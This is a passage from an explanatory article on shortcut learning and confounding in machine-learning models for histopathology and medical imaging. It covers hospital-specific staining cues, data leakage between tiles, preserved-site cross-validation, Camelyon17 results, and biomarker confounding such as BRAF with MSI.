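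Calibration has the same limitation. A model is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 are positive. The hospital model could be perfectly calibrated by scoring every slide from A at 0.8 and every slide from B at 0.2. If the association reversed, only 20% of the slides with a score of 0.8 would be positive.

Zech and colleagues found large calibration errors when they moved networks between hospitals. The calibration slope, which should be close to 1, was 0.047 when they applied the Mount Sinai network to NIH X-rays and 10.4 when they applied the NIH network at Mount Sinai. Recalibrating at the new hospital can correct the probabilities, but it needs local cases with known labels. It also cannot make a model that relies only on hospital identity distinguish between patients at the same hospital.

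### Different models with the same score

The hospital and biological models both score 0.80, so if a training procedure could produce either of them, the test score would give no reason to prefer one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Something arbitrary may determine which of these models the researchers get.

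D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the shortcut improves the score. The combined model is an example because it beats the biological one on the benchmark. Another is a skin-cancer classifier they cite, which relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink gave the model access to the doctors' judgement. Training for the best score will tend to produce a model that uses such a shortcut every time, whereas underspecification makes the result unpredictable.

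To measure that unpredictability, the researchers trained copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting values of some of the weights. They made 50 copies of one classifier of everyday photographs. Testing the copies on ordinary photographs barely revealed the differences between them. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on that test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

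The medical results are similar but less dramatic. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), but a statistical test suggested that sample size was unlikely to explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two copies with nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.

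Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. The extra variation looked like more than sampling noise for only one skin type (*p* = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

That work did not test pathology models. But developers often train several networks and keep the one with the best validation score. If the candidates differ mainly in which cues they use, that score is a poor basis for choosing one.

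### Failures hidden in the average

A pooled score can also hide a group of patients for whom the model works badly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification when the group is important but unlabelled in the data (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*).

One network was built to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on the X-ray, and 80% of the positive cases in the test set had one. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It was therefore worse at detecting untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

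A network can also do badly on a subgroup without using a shortcut. In another test, a network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that were subtle. Those 38 account for about 4 of the 12 fractures it missed. If it had missed all 38, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%. Subtle fractures are harder to see, so a weak subgroup result is a reason to look for a shortcut but not proof of one.

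Researchers can calculate a separate score only for a group they have identified. A radiologist found the drain problem by looking through the network's errors, then labelled the drains by hand. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried grouping the cases automatically by the network's internal features. In the high-error group, 17% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. But the same method failed to isolate the important subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

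Routine records are often not much help in finding the groups in which a model fails. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that, for medical models, these groups don't always match the information developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that performance can drop because of image properties that clinical records do not contain. In pathology, these might include section thickness or an undocumented change of stain. But some important groups are easier to define. For example, researchers who have both BRAF and MSI results can score a BRAF model separately on tumours with and without MSI.

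### Tiles from the same patient

Researchers sometimes create a shortcut themselves when they split the data. Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, compared two ways of doing it. A tile-wise split assigns tiles to training or testing at random, so one patient's tiles usually end up in both. A patient-wise split keeps all of a patient's tiles on the same side. The researchers measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. These are their cross-validation averages for one type of classifier:

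| Task | Tile-wise split | Patient-wise split |
|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant breast tumour | 0.989 | 0.695 |
| Eight types of breast tumour | 0.945 | 0.561 |
| Heart failure or no heart failure | 0.959 | 0.852 |
| Eleven normal organs | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The breast collection had 2,013 tiles from just 82 patients. Tiles from one tumour tend to look alike, so a network trained on some of a patient's tiles can recognise the patient in the others and repeat the label it learned. Accuracy in classifying organs hardly differs between the splits, perhaps because organs look so distinct that a network makes few errors even with a patient-wise split.

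Bussola and colleagues confirmed the explanation by giving each breast patient a random label, which all of that patient's tiles shared. The labels were then unrelated to biology, so a sound test should give a coefficient near zero. For the benign-or-malignant task, the patient-wise split gave −0.065, but the tile-wise split gave 0.354, a score the model could reach only by recognising patients.

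Their headline figure, an inflation of up to 41%, matches the difference between 0.945 and 0.561 as a percentage of 0.945. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites it as 41 percentage points, but the difference is about 0.38 on the coefficient's scale.

Bussola and colleagues found that several published studies of the breast collection had split it tile by tile, and that others did not say how they had kept patients apart. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) raises a similar question about a well-known competition for grading prostate biopsies, where it is unclear whether the entrants kept patients apart during development. But the organisers also tested the entries on separate American and European cohorts, and leakage during development could not have inflated those results.

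A patient-wise split prevents a network from scoring well by recognising patients. But it puts slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, so the network can still use the two-hospital shortcut.

### When a predictive cue is good enough

If a cue predicts the label well, it may not matter for some uses whether the cue is biology or a shortcut. Suppose that A and B use the combined model only on their own patients, and that neither the stains nor the mix of cases ever changes. The model's AUROC on those patients is 0.90, and the tint gives useful information about local rates. A slide with the biological sign has a 94% chance of being positive if it comes from A but only a 50% chance if it comes from B, and a sensible doctor would take that difference into account too.

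*ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance from patient data at four hospitals, states that its pooled results measure performance across those hospitals, not transfer to others. An in-distribution test like this suits a tool that only those four hospitals will use, provided that their patients and practices stay much the same.

That condition is hard to guarantee, because a laboratory can buy a new scanner or change its stain, and a hospital can start receiving different referrals. Keeping a model at one hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and Zech and colleagues' network identified the correct department for every test image. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A model could learn to give higher pneumonia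 scores to images from the wards' machines, and it would start making errors if the hospital moved or replaced those machines.

A cue can also be stable but have little clinical value. Chest drains accompany pneumothorax almost everywhere, so a network that detects drains might do well at many hospitals. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department it could miss patients who have not been treated yet and so have no drain. The hospital model is no more useful to a doctor at A. It identifies only the hospital, which the doctor already knows, so it gives every patient there the same score.

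Where local rates matter, combining them with the model's score as a separate, visible number is safer than letting a network infer them from the stain. Staff can then update the rate when their patient population changes, and a new batch of dye will not affect it.

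## What happens to scores when hospitals are kept apart

A network can use a hospital's tint to predict labels only if it was trained on labelled slides with that tint. External validation can check for this, but it requires a second collection of slides. For the many researchers who have only TCGA, Howard and colleagues devised preserved-site cross-validation, which splits a single collection so that no hospital's slides appear in both the training and test sets.

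### Assigning whole hospitals to folds

Ordinary cross-validation divides patients into folds, usually with the same share of positive labels in each. Preserved-site cross-validation divides hospitals instead, so all of a hospital's slides stay in one fold. This makes the labels harder to balance, because hospitals differ in size and in their mix of patients. A careless division could put most of the positive patients in one fold, leaving few for training when that fold is the test set.

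Howard and colleagues let an optimisation program choose the division. Let *n*(*s*, *f*) be the number of patients at hospital *s* with label *f*, and let *m*(*s*, *c*) be 1 if hospital *s* goes into fold *c* and 0 if it does not. With *k* folds, a perfectly balanced fold contains 1/*k* of the patients with each label. The program looks for the values of *m* that minimise

error = Σ over all *f* and *c* of [ Σₛ *m*(*s*, *c*) *n*(*s*, *f*) − (1/*k*) Σₛ *n*(*s*, *f*) ]²

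while placing every hospital in exactly one fold. This is a form of quadratic programming, because the error is a sum of squares.

Suppose four hypothetical hospitals are split into two folds. Hospital W has 30 positive patients and 10 negative ones, X has 10 and 30, and Y and Z have 20 of each. A balanced fold would contain 40 positives and 40 negatives. Pairing W with X and Y with Z achieves this, so the error is 0. Pairing W with Y and X with Z gives one fold 50 positives and 30 negatives, and the other 30 positives and 50 negatives. Each of the four counts is then off by 10, and the squared differences add up to an error of 400.

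Howard and colleagues otherwise used ordinary three-fold cross-validation, training on two folds, testing on the third, and averaging the three AUROCs. They then repeated this with the same type of network, but with folds assigned without regard to hospital. The difference between the two averages estimates how much of the second average came from training on data from the test hospitals.

### Fifty-eight features tested both ways

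The comparison covered 58 features across the six TCGA cohorts, including mutations, tumour grade, ancestry and survival. Keeping hospitals apart lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, with individual results ranging from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. With ordinary folds, the networks predicted 56 of the features better than chance. When hospitals were kept apart, the AUROC fell for 51 of those features, and 20 of the 56 could no longer be predicted significantly better than chance.

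| Feature | Cancer | Ordinary folds | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Progression within three years | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
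| Mucinous tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The score for predicting ancestry in breast cancer fell the most. Researchers who reported only the 0.798 could have claimed that breast tumours visibly differ by ancestry, even though the network did no better than chance at hospitals it had not seen. The ALK result matters for treatment because drugs exist for lung cancers in which the ALK gene has fused with another.

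The features that models could still predict mostly have a known effect on how the tissue looks. Keeping hospitals apart made no difference to the prediction of grade in head and neck cancer, or of HER2, a protein that some breast cancers overproduce. It barely affected the prediction of ER status, the distinction between ductal and lobular breast cancer, or grade in kidney cancer. MSI and BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer also remained detectable, as did TP53 mutations in three of the cohorts. These predictions evidently do not require recognising individual hospitals, but they could still depend on correlated biology.

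Correcting the colours helped only a little. Scores still fell for 85% to 89% of the predictable features, depending on the method, compared with 91% without correction. The share of features that became undetectable dropped more, from 36% to between 18% and 27%.

### European patients at the University of Chicago

If the networks were inferring ancestry from the hospital, they should tend to misclassify patients whose ancestry differs from that of most patients at their hospital. The University of Chicago was the only contributor to the breast collection whose patients were mostly of African ancestry (17 of the 20 in this test). A network trained on other slides from Chicago might learn to associate their appearance with African ancestry, and then misclassify Chicago's patients of European ancestry.

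Howard and colleagues took the Chicago tiles that each network classified as African and calculated what share came from European patients. As they had predicted, the share was significantly higher with ordinary folds than with hospitals kept apart. However, the result depends on just three European patients. The significance test also treated 2,206 tiles as independent, although tiles from one patient tend to look alike, so it overstates the certainty.

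Women of African ancestry with breast cancer have worse outcomes on average, and delayed or inadequate treatment may be part of the reason. Howard and colleagues worry that a model that can infer ancestry from how a hospital stains its slides could reproduce these inequities.

### Other reasons for a fall

A score can also fall because the folds are badly balanced. The optimiser balanced the folds perfectly for 32 of the 58 features, but for seven it left at least one fold more than ten patients away from the ideal. All seven were in the colorectal cohort, which had fewer contributors. Imbalance therefore can't explain the results for ancestry in breast cancer or ALK in lung cancer, though Howard and colleagues concede that it may explain the small fall for mucinous tumours. For MSI, one fold held more than three-quarters of the patients because a single contributor had supplied most of those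 with a known MSI status, but the AUROC did not fall significantly.

When few patients have a mutation, the AUROC depends on how the model ranks a handful of slides, so chance is harder to rule out. Howard and colleagues accept that it may explain some of the drops. Several scores were well below the 0.5 expected by chance, such as 0.417 for ALK in lung adenocarcinoma and 0.386 for PIK3R1 mutations in squamous lung cancer. Either these low scores are noise from small numbers, or the networks had learned hospital cues that were linked to the opposite label at the new hospitals, and the published comparison isn't enough to tell which.

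The researchers also could not rule out real differences between patients as a cause of the falls in score. If a link between tissue and label exists only among one hospital's patients, it cannot raise the score under preserved-site cross-validation, which never trains and tests a network on the same hospital. The researchers favour staining as the main cause, partly because, for the most affected features, their breast cancer networks arranged slides along a gradient from purple to pink, but they call the cause debatable.

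For someone deciding whether to use a model at a new hospital, the size of the drop in scores matters more than its cause. Evidence from outside TCGA broadly supports the method. Howard and colleagues cite earlier models for MSI and BRAF in colorectal cancer that worked on external cohorts, and a study in which up to 32% of the genetic alterations predictable in TCGA's breast cancers were undetectable in two other cohorts.

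### Tumour detection at an unseen hospital

Camelyon17-WILDS is a standard test for tumour detection with a fixed division of hospitals. It is one of ten datasets in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that measures how well models perform when the test data differ from the training data. It uses 50 Camelyon lymph-node slides on which pathologists had outlined the tumour, ten from each of the five Dutch hospitals. The slides are cut into tiles of 96 by 96 pixels, and a tile is labelled positive if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour.

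| Part of the dataset | Source | Tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides from three hospitals | 302,436 |
| Familiar-hospital validation | The same 30 slides | 33,560 |
| New-hospital validation | 10 slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 |
| Test | 10 slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 |

The fifth hospital was chosen for the test because its tiles looked the most distinctive. The labels were balanced so that half the tiles from every hospital contain tumour, and a model that recognised only the hospital would therefore score 50%. The dataset measures how well the visual features learned at three hospitals work at another. Unlike the TCGA comparison, it does not measure how much a model gains from differences in tumour rates between hospitals.

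The creators trained a standard network from scratch ten times with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 93.2% on new tiles from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Three training methods designed to make models more robust did no better at the fifth hospital, averaging between 59.5% and 68.4%.

The 93.2% baseline is generous because its test tiles come from the same slides as the training tiles. Neighbouring tiles overlap by two-thirds, so the network had already trained on parts of some test tiles. Some of the 23-point gap may therefore come from this leakage.

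To check whether accuracy was low on the fifth hospital's slides because tumour is harder to spot on them, the creators moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The test slides were the same in both cases, so their difficulty can't explain the improvement. This suggests that the network's unfamiliarity with the hospital's slides was a large part of the problem.

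Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied a lot between the ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some of the networks did well everywhere, but the creators could not reliably identify them from the training and validation data, so they ask anyone submitting results to report ten runs.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Camelyon17-WILDS is still in use. *THUNDER* (2025), for instance, includes it among the 16 datasets on which it compares 23 foundation models. The gap still appears when researchers train the original type of network from scratch. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), such a network scored 96.6% on new tiles from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on tiles from the two held-out hospitals.

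Other networks do far better. *HypCBC* (2026) reports 94.0% accuracy at the test hospital using ordinary training, with no special method for handling new hospitals. Accuracy at the validation hospital was 91.2%, so the test hospital, chosen because its slides look unusual, was no longer the harder of the two. Much of the improvement over 2020 probably comes from the starting network, since the 2020 result also used ordinary training.

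The highest scores come from pathology foundation models. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained simple classifiers on embeddings from eight pre-trained models, using one Camelyon17 hospital at a time, and tested each classifier at the other four. The mean AUROC across the 20 pairs of training and test hospitals ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text, to 0.996 for the pathology model Virchow2, which leaves little room for improvement in ranking tiles.

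These figures are not directly comparable with the original 70.3%, because Koyun split the data differently and used a different measure, and the models had also been trained on huge collections of other images. The WILDS creators keep a separate leaderboard for pre-trained networks for this last reason, and *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) states that its own results with pre-trained features are not a standard entry.

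A high AUROC at a new hospital also does not guarantee reliable probabilities. Koyun found that calibration error depended more on the classifier's test hospital than on its training hospital. The standard deviation of the average calibration error was 0.043 across test hospitals and 0.020 across training hospitals.

Scores for whole slides are further from perfect than scores for tiles. *KHiM-Mamba* (2026) trained slide classifiers on Camelyon16, an earlier collection, and tested them at each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals. The best model's AUROC ranged from 0.865 to 0.956 across the hospitals. Radboud contributed to both collections, so at least one hospital was not new to the model, although the paper calls all five independent.

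### How much depends on the choice of hospital

A single external test can give a misleading impression of how well a model travels. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) includes a grid in which a network trained at each Camelyon17 hospital is tested at all five. These are the results for two of the networks, on held-out images:

| Trained at | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
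|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 98.9% | 94.1% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Hospital 2 | 82.5% | 98.1% | 67.0% | 89.6% | 58.8% |

The two networks perform almost equally well on data from the same source as their training data, but at other hospitals one averages 95.3% and the other 74.5%. Researchers who tested the second network only at Hospital 4 would have reported a modest fall to 89.6% and missed that it does little better than guessing at Hospital 5.

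Internal scores are also a poor guide to which version of a network to deploy. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) compares ways of choosing among versions of a network saved during training. In one run, the version chosen by ordinary validation scored 53.1% at the unseen hospital, while the best saved version scored 73.2%. Couture describes a similar problem with feature extractors for breast cancer subtypes. An extractor trained on tissue images and one trained on everyday photographs performed about equally well in most tests, but the tissue-trained one was significantly better on slides from an unfamiliar scanner.

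### What external validation can't show

External validation removes one advantage, that of having trained on labelled slides from the test hospital. A good result, like STAMP's on CPTAC, is valuable evidence that the model can work on similar patients, but it doesn't show which cue the model relies on.

The term "external validation" needs checking. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* has a section on external validation in which its stomach-slide method reaches an AUROC of 0.992 on lymph-node slides from Camelyon16. The researchers retrained the classifiers on those slides and used ordinary cross-validation within a single hospital. They correctly describe this as a check that the architecture works on another task, but a reader who saw only the heading might think that a finished model had succeeded at a new hospital.

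It also matters how new the cohort is to the model. The Camelyon17 test uses unfamiliar slides, but *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) points out that its hospitals all belong to one collection. They are all Dutch, and the same project set the rules for labelling tumour. A model that does well there has not yet been tested on patients from another country or against another team's labelling standards. Even separate collections can share a supplier, as TCGA and CPTAC appear to.

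The score also depends on which patients are in the cohort. Imagine a detector that finds 98% of large metastases and 70% of small ones at every hospital. If 80% of the metastases in the original test set are large, its sensitivity there is 92.4%. At a hospital where only 20% are large, its sensitivity is 75.6%, although the detector works exactly as before. The reverse can happen too, so a model that has lost accuracy on both kinds of metastasis could still get a better overall score at a hospital with easier cases. (A change in the number of positives alone would not affect sensitivity or AUROC, but a change in how easy they are to recognise affects both.)

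Therefore, neither a lower score nor a stable one at a new hospital proves whether a model relies on a shortcut. The WILDS paper recommends comparing a model trained elsewhere with one whose training included local data, using the same test cases. It did this by moving a slide into the training data. The comparison distinguishes difficult cases from unfamiliar ones, but it requires labelled local slides, which many hospitals don't have.

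Howard and colleagues warn that a model can pass external validation and still retain biases learned from hospitals' staining patterns. Where the outcome varies a lot between hospitals, they recommend further prospective validation at individual institutions before anyone uses the model.

Reliance on correlated biology is the hardest problem to detect by keeping hospitals apart. A cue such as tumor grade can accompany a mutation at every hospital, so testing at more hospitals won't reveal that a model relies on that cue.

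## When a model predicts a biomarker from other features of the tumour

Researchers can check whether a model relies on a feature such as grade by testing it on patients whose tumours all have the same grade. If the model predicts a mutation mainly from grade, it should do badly at separating mutated from unmutated tumours in that group. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They concluded that biomarkers in the available datasets are strongly linked to one another and to features such as grade, so models learn a combined signal instead of isolating one biomarker.

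The researchers began with two existing types of slide classifier. CLAM pools tiles by attention, while SlideGraph joins parts of the slide into a graph, so its prediction can depend on their arrangement. When a reviewer asked for other approaches, the researchers added classifiers that use embeddings from TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. Pathologists usually state a tumour's grade in the report, so TITAN may encode grade especially well.

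### BRAF mutations and MSI in colorectal cancer

Colorectal tumours with MSI often have a BRAF mutation, and tumours without MSI (microsatellite-stable tumours) rarely do. MSI tumours also tend to look distinctive. Many contain pools of mucus, large numbers of lymphocytes or solid sheets of tumour cells. A network trained to predict BRAF can therefore do well by recognising MSI. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 patients:

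| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 100 | 100 |
| Microsatellite-stable | 40 | 760 |

A model that detects MSI perfectly and responds to nothing else would have an AUROC of 0.80 for BRAF. It would wrongly classify 100 MSI tumours as BRAF-mutated and miss the 40 stable tumours that have the mutation. Some of the patients with those 100 MSI tumours might have Lynch syndrome, an inherited defect in DNA repair that typically produces MSI tumours without a BRAF mutation.

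These errors matter because doctors use different drugs for the two biomarkers, as Dawood and colleagues explain in their replies to reviewers, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. MSI strongly predicts a response to immunotherapies such as pembrolizumab. For the BRAF V600E mutation, doctors combine drugs that block the BRAF pathway with one that blocks EGFR, a receptor for growth signals. A model that confuses MSI with the BRAF mutation could therefore lead a doctor to the wrong treatment despite a good AUROC.

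Real models seem to confuse BRAF mutations with MSI. When Dawood and colleagues scored their BRAF models separately on MSI and microsatellite-stable tumours, the AUROC dropped substantially. So did the AUROC of their MSI models when they split the patients by BRAF status.

A Dresden-led group, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), had already found a similar pattern in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*. They trained a network on 731 patients to predict many genetic alterations at once and tested it on 645 patients from two other cohorts. The mean AUROC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. Most of the mutations the network predicted well were ones that accompany MSI. Within the microsatellite-stable tumours, AUROCs were only about 0.60 to 0.70, and BRAF scores were only slightly higher for the 39 mutated tumours than for the unmutated ones.

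Gustav and colleagues also trained a version of the network without MSI as a target. The AUROC for BRAF fell only from 0.83 to 0.82 in one test cohort and from 0.77 to 0.76 in the other. Apparently, a network can learn what MSI looks like from the labels for the accompanying mutations alone.

A heatmap would not necessarily expose the problem. One patient in the test set had an MSI tumour with normal BRAF, but the network gave it high scores for both MSI and a BRAF mutation. The heatmaps, which show the tissue behind each prediction, highlighted similar areas of the tumour. These areas contained mucus, which is typical of MSI and also often accompanies BRAF mutations, so nothing in the heatmaps looked wrong.

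External validation would not necessarily reveal this problem either, because BRAF mutations and MSI tend to occur together at other hospitals too. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* used a large external cohort and described the prediction of both MSI and BRAF mutations as clinical-grade.

### How the test works

Dawood and colleagues start with the patients' laboratory and clinical results, before any model is involved, and look for pairs of features that are linked. They measure each link with an odds ratio. In the invented table, the odds of a BRAF mutation are 100 to 100 among MSI tumours and 40 to 760 among stable ones, so the odds ratio is

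(100 × 760) / (100 × 40) = 19

A ratio of 1 would mean no link, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the two features tend to exclude each other.

Even unrelated features will look somewhat linked in a small sample. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed. Suppose four of eight patients have MSI and the same four have BRAF mutations. There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight, so the probability of this match by chance is 1 in 70.

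Testing many pairs can also produce false links by chance. Twenty biomarkers form 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold nine or ten of them would appear linked even if none were. The researchers therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. They analysed each cohort separately because two features can be linked in one cohort and not in another.

If a feature is significantly linked to the target biomarker, the researchers divide the patients into groups by that feature and calculate the model's AUROC within each group. For the invented BRAF model, the AUROC is 0.50 among MSI tumours and 0.50 among stable ones, because it gives every tumour in a group the same score.

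An AUROC from a small group can be low by chance, and a permutation test estimates how likely that is. One version keeps every model score the same but shuffles the MSI labels, separately among the BRAF-mutated and the unmutated patients. The shuffled "MSI" group has the same number of mutated and unmutated tumours as the real one, but they are chosen without regard to MSI status. Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times gives the range of AUROCs to expect by chance in a group of that size. If only 10 of the 1,000 are as low as the real one, MSI status probably affects the scores.

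A reviewer questioned the use of AUROC because it can hide shifts in the scores that would make a threshold useless. Dawood and colleagues replied that they used it only to detect dependence on other features. They agreed that anyone judging whether a model is fit for use should look at its performance at a fixed threshold.

### TP53 in endometrial cancer

The most detailed figures in the published exchange are for TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer. The researchers trained two classifiers on TITAN embeddings from TCGA and tested them on TCGA and CPTAC. One was a logistic regression, which predicts a single biomarker from a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. The other was a small neural network that predicts several biomarkers at once.

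| Classifier on TITAN embeddings | Test cohort | AUROC, all cases | AUROC, high-grade cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Multi-biomarker network | TCGA | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Multi-biomarker network | CPTAC | 0.74 | 0.60 |

All four scores were lower among high-grade cases, so some of each classifier's success came from telling high-grade tumours from low-grade ones. In TCGA, though, both classifiers still ranked tumours fairly well when all of them were high-grade, which means they had learned something besides grade.

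Another TP53 model, also trained on TCGA, had an AUROC of 0.70 on high-grade TCGA cases but 0.36, which is worse than guessing, on high-grade CPTAC cases. High-grade tumours are more likely than others to have TP53 mutations in TCGA but less likely in CPTAC, and Dawood and colleagues attribute the fall to this difference.

That difference could explain a fall in the score for all cases, but it doesn't easily explain a fall among high-grade cases alone. When every tumour is high-grade, a model's ability to separate high-grade from low-grade tumours can't affect its score, and a change in the proportion of mutated tumours does not in itself alter the AUROC. The logistic regression's score also fell between the high-grade groups, from 0.77 to 0.53, which is hard to explain for the same reason. "High-grade" may cover a range of appearances that relate to TP53 differently in the two cohorts. Differences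 in staining and scanning could also have contributed. The replies give no confidence intervals for these figures, so chance may account for part of the fall too.

### Comparison with grade alone

Pathologists already grade tumours, so Dawood and colleagues also tested how well grade predicts biomarkers without any AI. Grade can be treated as a model with three possible scores. Suppose that of 100 positive tumours, 5 are grade 1, 20 are grade 2 and 75 are grade 3, and that the corresponding numbers for 100 negative tumours are 30, 40 and 30. If each positive tumour is paired with each negative one, the positive tumour has the higher grade in 58.5% of pairs and the grades tie in 32%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.745.

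The University of Warwick press release reports accuracy scores of "just over 80%" for the AI systems and "around 75%" for grade alone on certain prediction tasks, without specifying the exact metric or the biomarkers. Because the study relied mainly on AUROC, the figures are probably AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.75 rather than percentages of patients classified correctly. The paper's abstract is more cautious, describing the gain over routine features such as grade as modest for several biomarkers.

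A network can, unsurprisingly, learn grade from the slides. *Image analysis with deep learning to predict breast cancer grade, ER status* trained classifiers on 571 breast tumours and tested them on another 288. The classifiers separated high-grade tumours from the rest with 82% accuracy and determined ER status with 84% accuracy. Errors in ER status were significantly more common among Luminal B tumours. These are mostly ER-positive but tend to look more aggressive than other ER-positive tumours, so we would expect an ER classifier that partly uses grade to misclassify them more often.

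Branson, who heads AI at the drug company GSK, argues in the press release that a model with no information beyond grade has only automated a shortcut. That is reasonable, but comparing two AUROCs doesn't show how much information a model adds. In the earlier two-hospital example, the hospital and biological models each scored 0.80, and together they scored 0.90. A model with the same AUROC as grade could also be useful if it made different mistakes. The better test is whether adding the model's score to the grade improves the prediction.

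Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, came close to running that test. They studied TP53 predictions from BRAVE, a foundation model adapted to breast cancer. To find out whether BRAVE was just recognising the tumour's subtype, they tested it within the subtype that has hormone receptors but no excess of HER2. The AUROC within that subtype was 0.835, compared with 0.830 for all breast cancers. BRAVE's score also remained associated with TP53 mutations after they adjusted for age, stage, histological type, molecular subtype and the amount of genetic damage in the tumour. Adding the score to those variables raised the AUROC by 4.8%.

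This is good evidence that BRAVE does more than recognise subtypes. But the adjustment did not include grade, which varies a good deal within the subtype tested, so part of BRAVE's success could still come from detecting grade. The result for another gene, PIK3CA, was much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.619 within the subtype and 0.644 overall.

### The reviewers' objections

One of the three reviewers of Dawood and colleagues' manuscript asked whether the problem was specific to the models they had chosen, since other researchers had reported robust results with models that predict several variables together. Dawood and colleagues replied that those studies had mostly measured overall accuracy and had not checked whether it was maintained within subgroups. They also added the TITAN experiments, which showed the same kinds of drop in accuracy. For example, the accuracy of ER prediction fell significantly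 among breast cancers with a CDH1 mutation.

The new results only partly address the objection. Dependence on other features persisted with a newer foundation model, but the choice of classifier still made a large difference. On all CPTAC endometrial cases, the multi-biomarker network scored 0.74 and the logistic regression 0.61, using the same TITAN embeddings. Gustav and colleagues also found that predicting several targets together raised the AUROC for BRAF from 0.72 to 0.78, although their network still depended heavily on the appearance of MSI.

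Another reviewer suspected that the results reflected differences between patient populations more than tumour biology. In reply, the researchers compared biomarker-positive and biomarker-negative breast cancer patients in TCGA. Age and sex differed little between the groups, and race differed moderately at most. Grade and molecular subtype differed more, which suggests that they are more likely to have confounded the results.

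The researchers then repeated their analysis by grade in 717 White patients. The AUROC for predicting ER status was 0.85 in the whole group but only 0.66 in grade 1 tumours. Because all the patients were White, differences in race cannot have caused that fall. The 0.66 is probably imprecise, because very few grade 1 breast cancers are ER-negative. The patients could also have differed in other ways.

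Dawood and colleagues also trained separate TITAN classifiers for each grade of breast cancer. The AUROC for TP53 was 0.84 when one classifier covered all grades, but about 0.73 when each grade had its own. They argue that such a drop is expected if differences between grades had inflated the combined score. But each separate classifier had fewer patients to learn from, which could lower its score even if grade played no part. Training one classifier on all the patients and testing it within each grade avoids this problem.

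The same reviewer wanted the researchers to build the links between biomarkers into a better model. The researchers answered that their multi-biomarker network already learned from those links and still did worse within subgroups. They added that they had set out to diagnose the problem, not to solve it. Fixing it with more data would be difficult, because the training set would need enough patients with nearly every plausible combination of biomarkers.

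The third reviewer called the paper excellent and mainly asked for clearer explanations. After the revision, only this reviewer sent a new report. The editors had been waiting for a second report but went ahead without it, so there is no record of what the other two reviewers thought of the replies.

### When grade is an effect of the mutation

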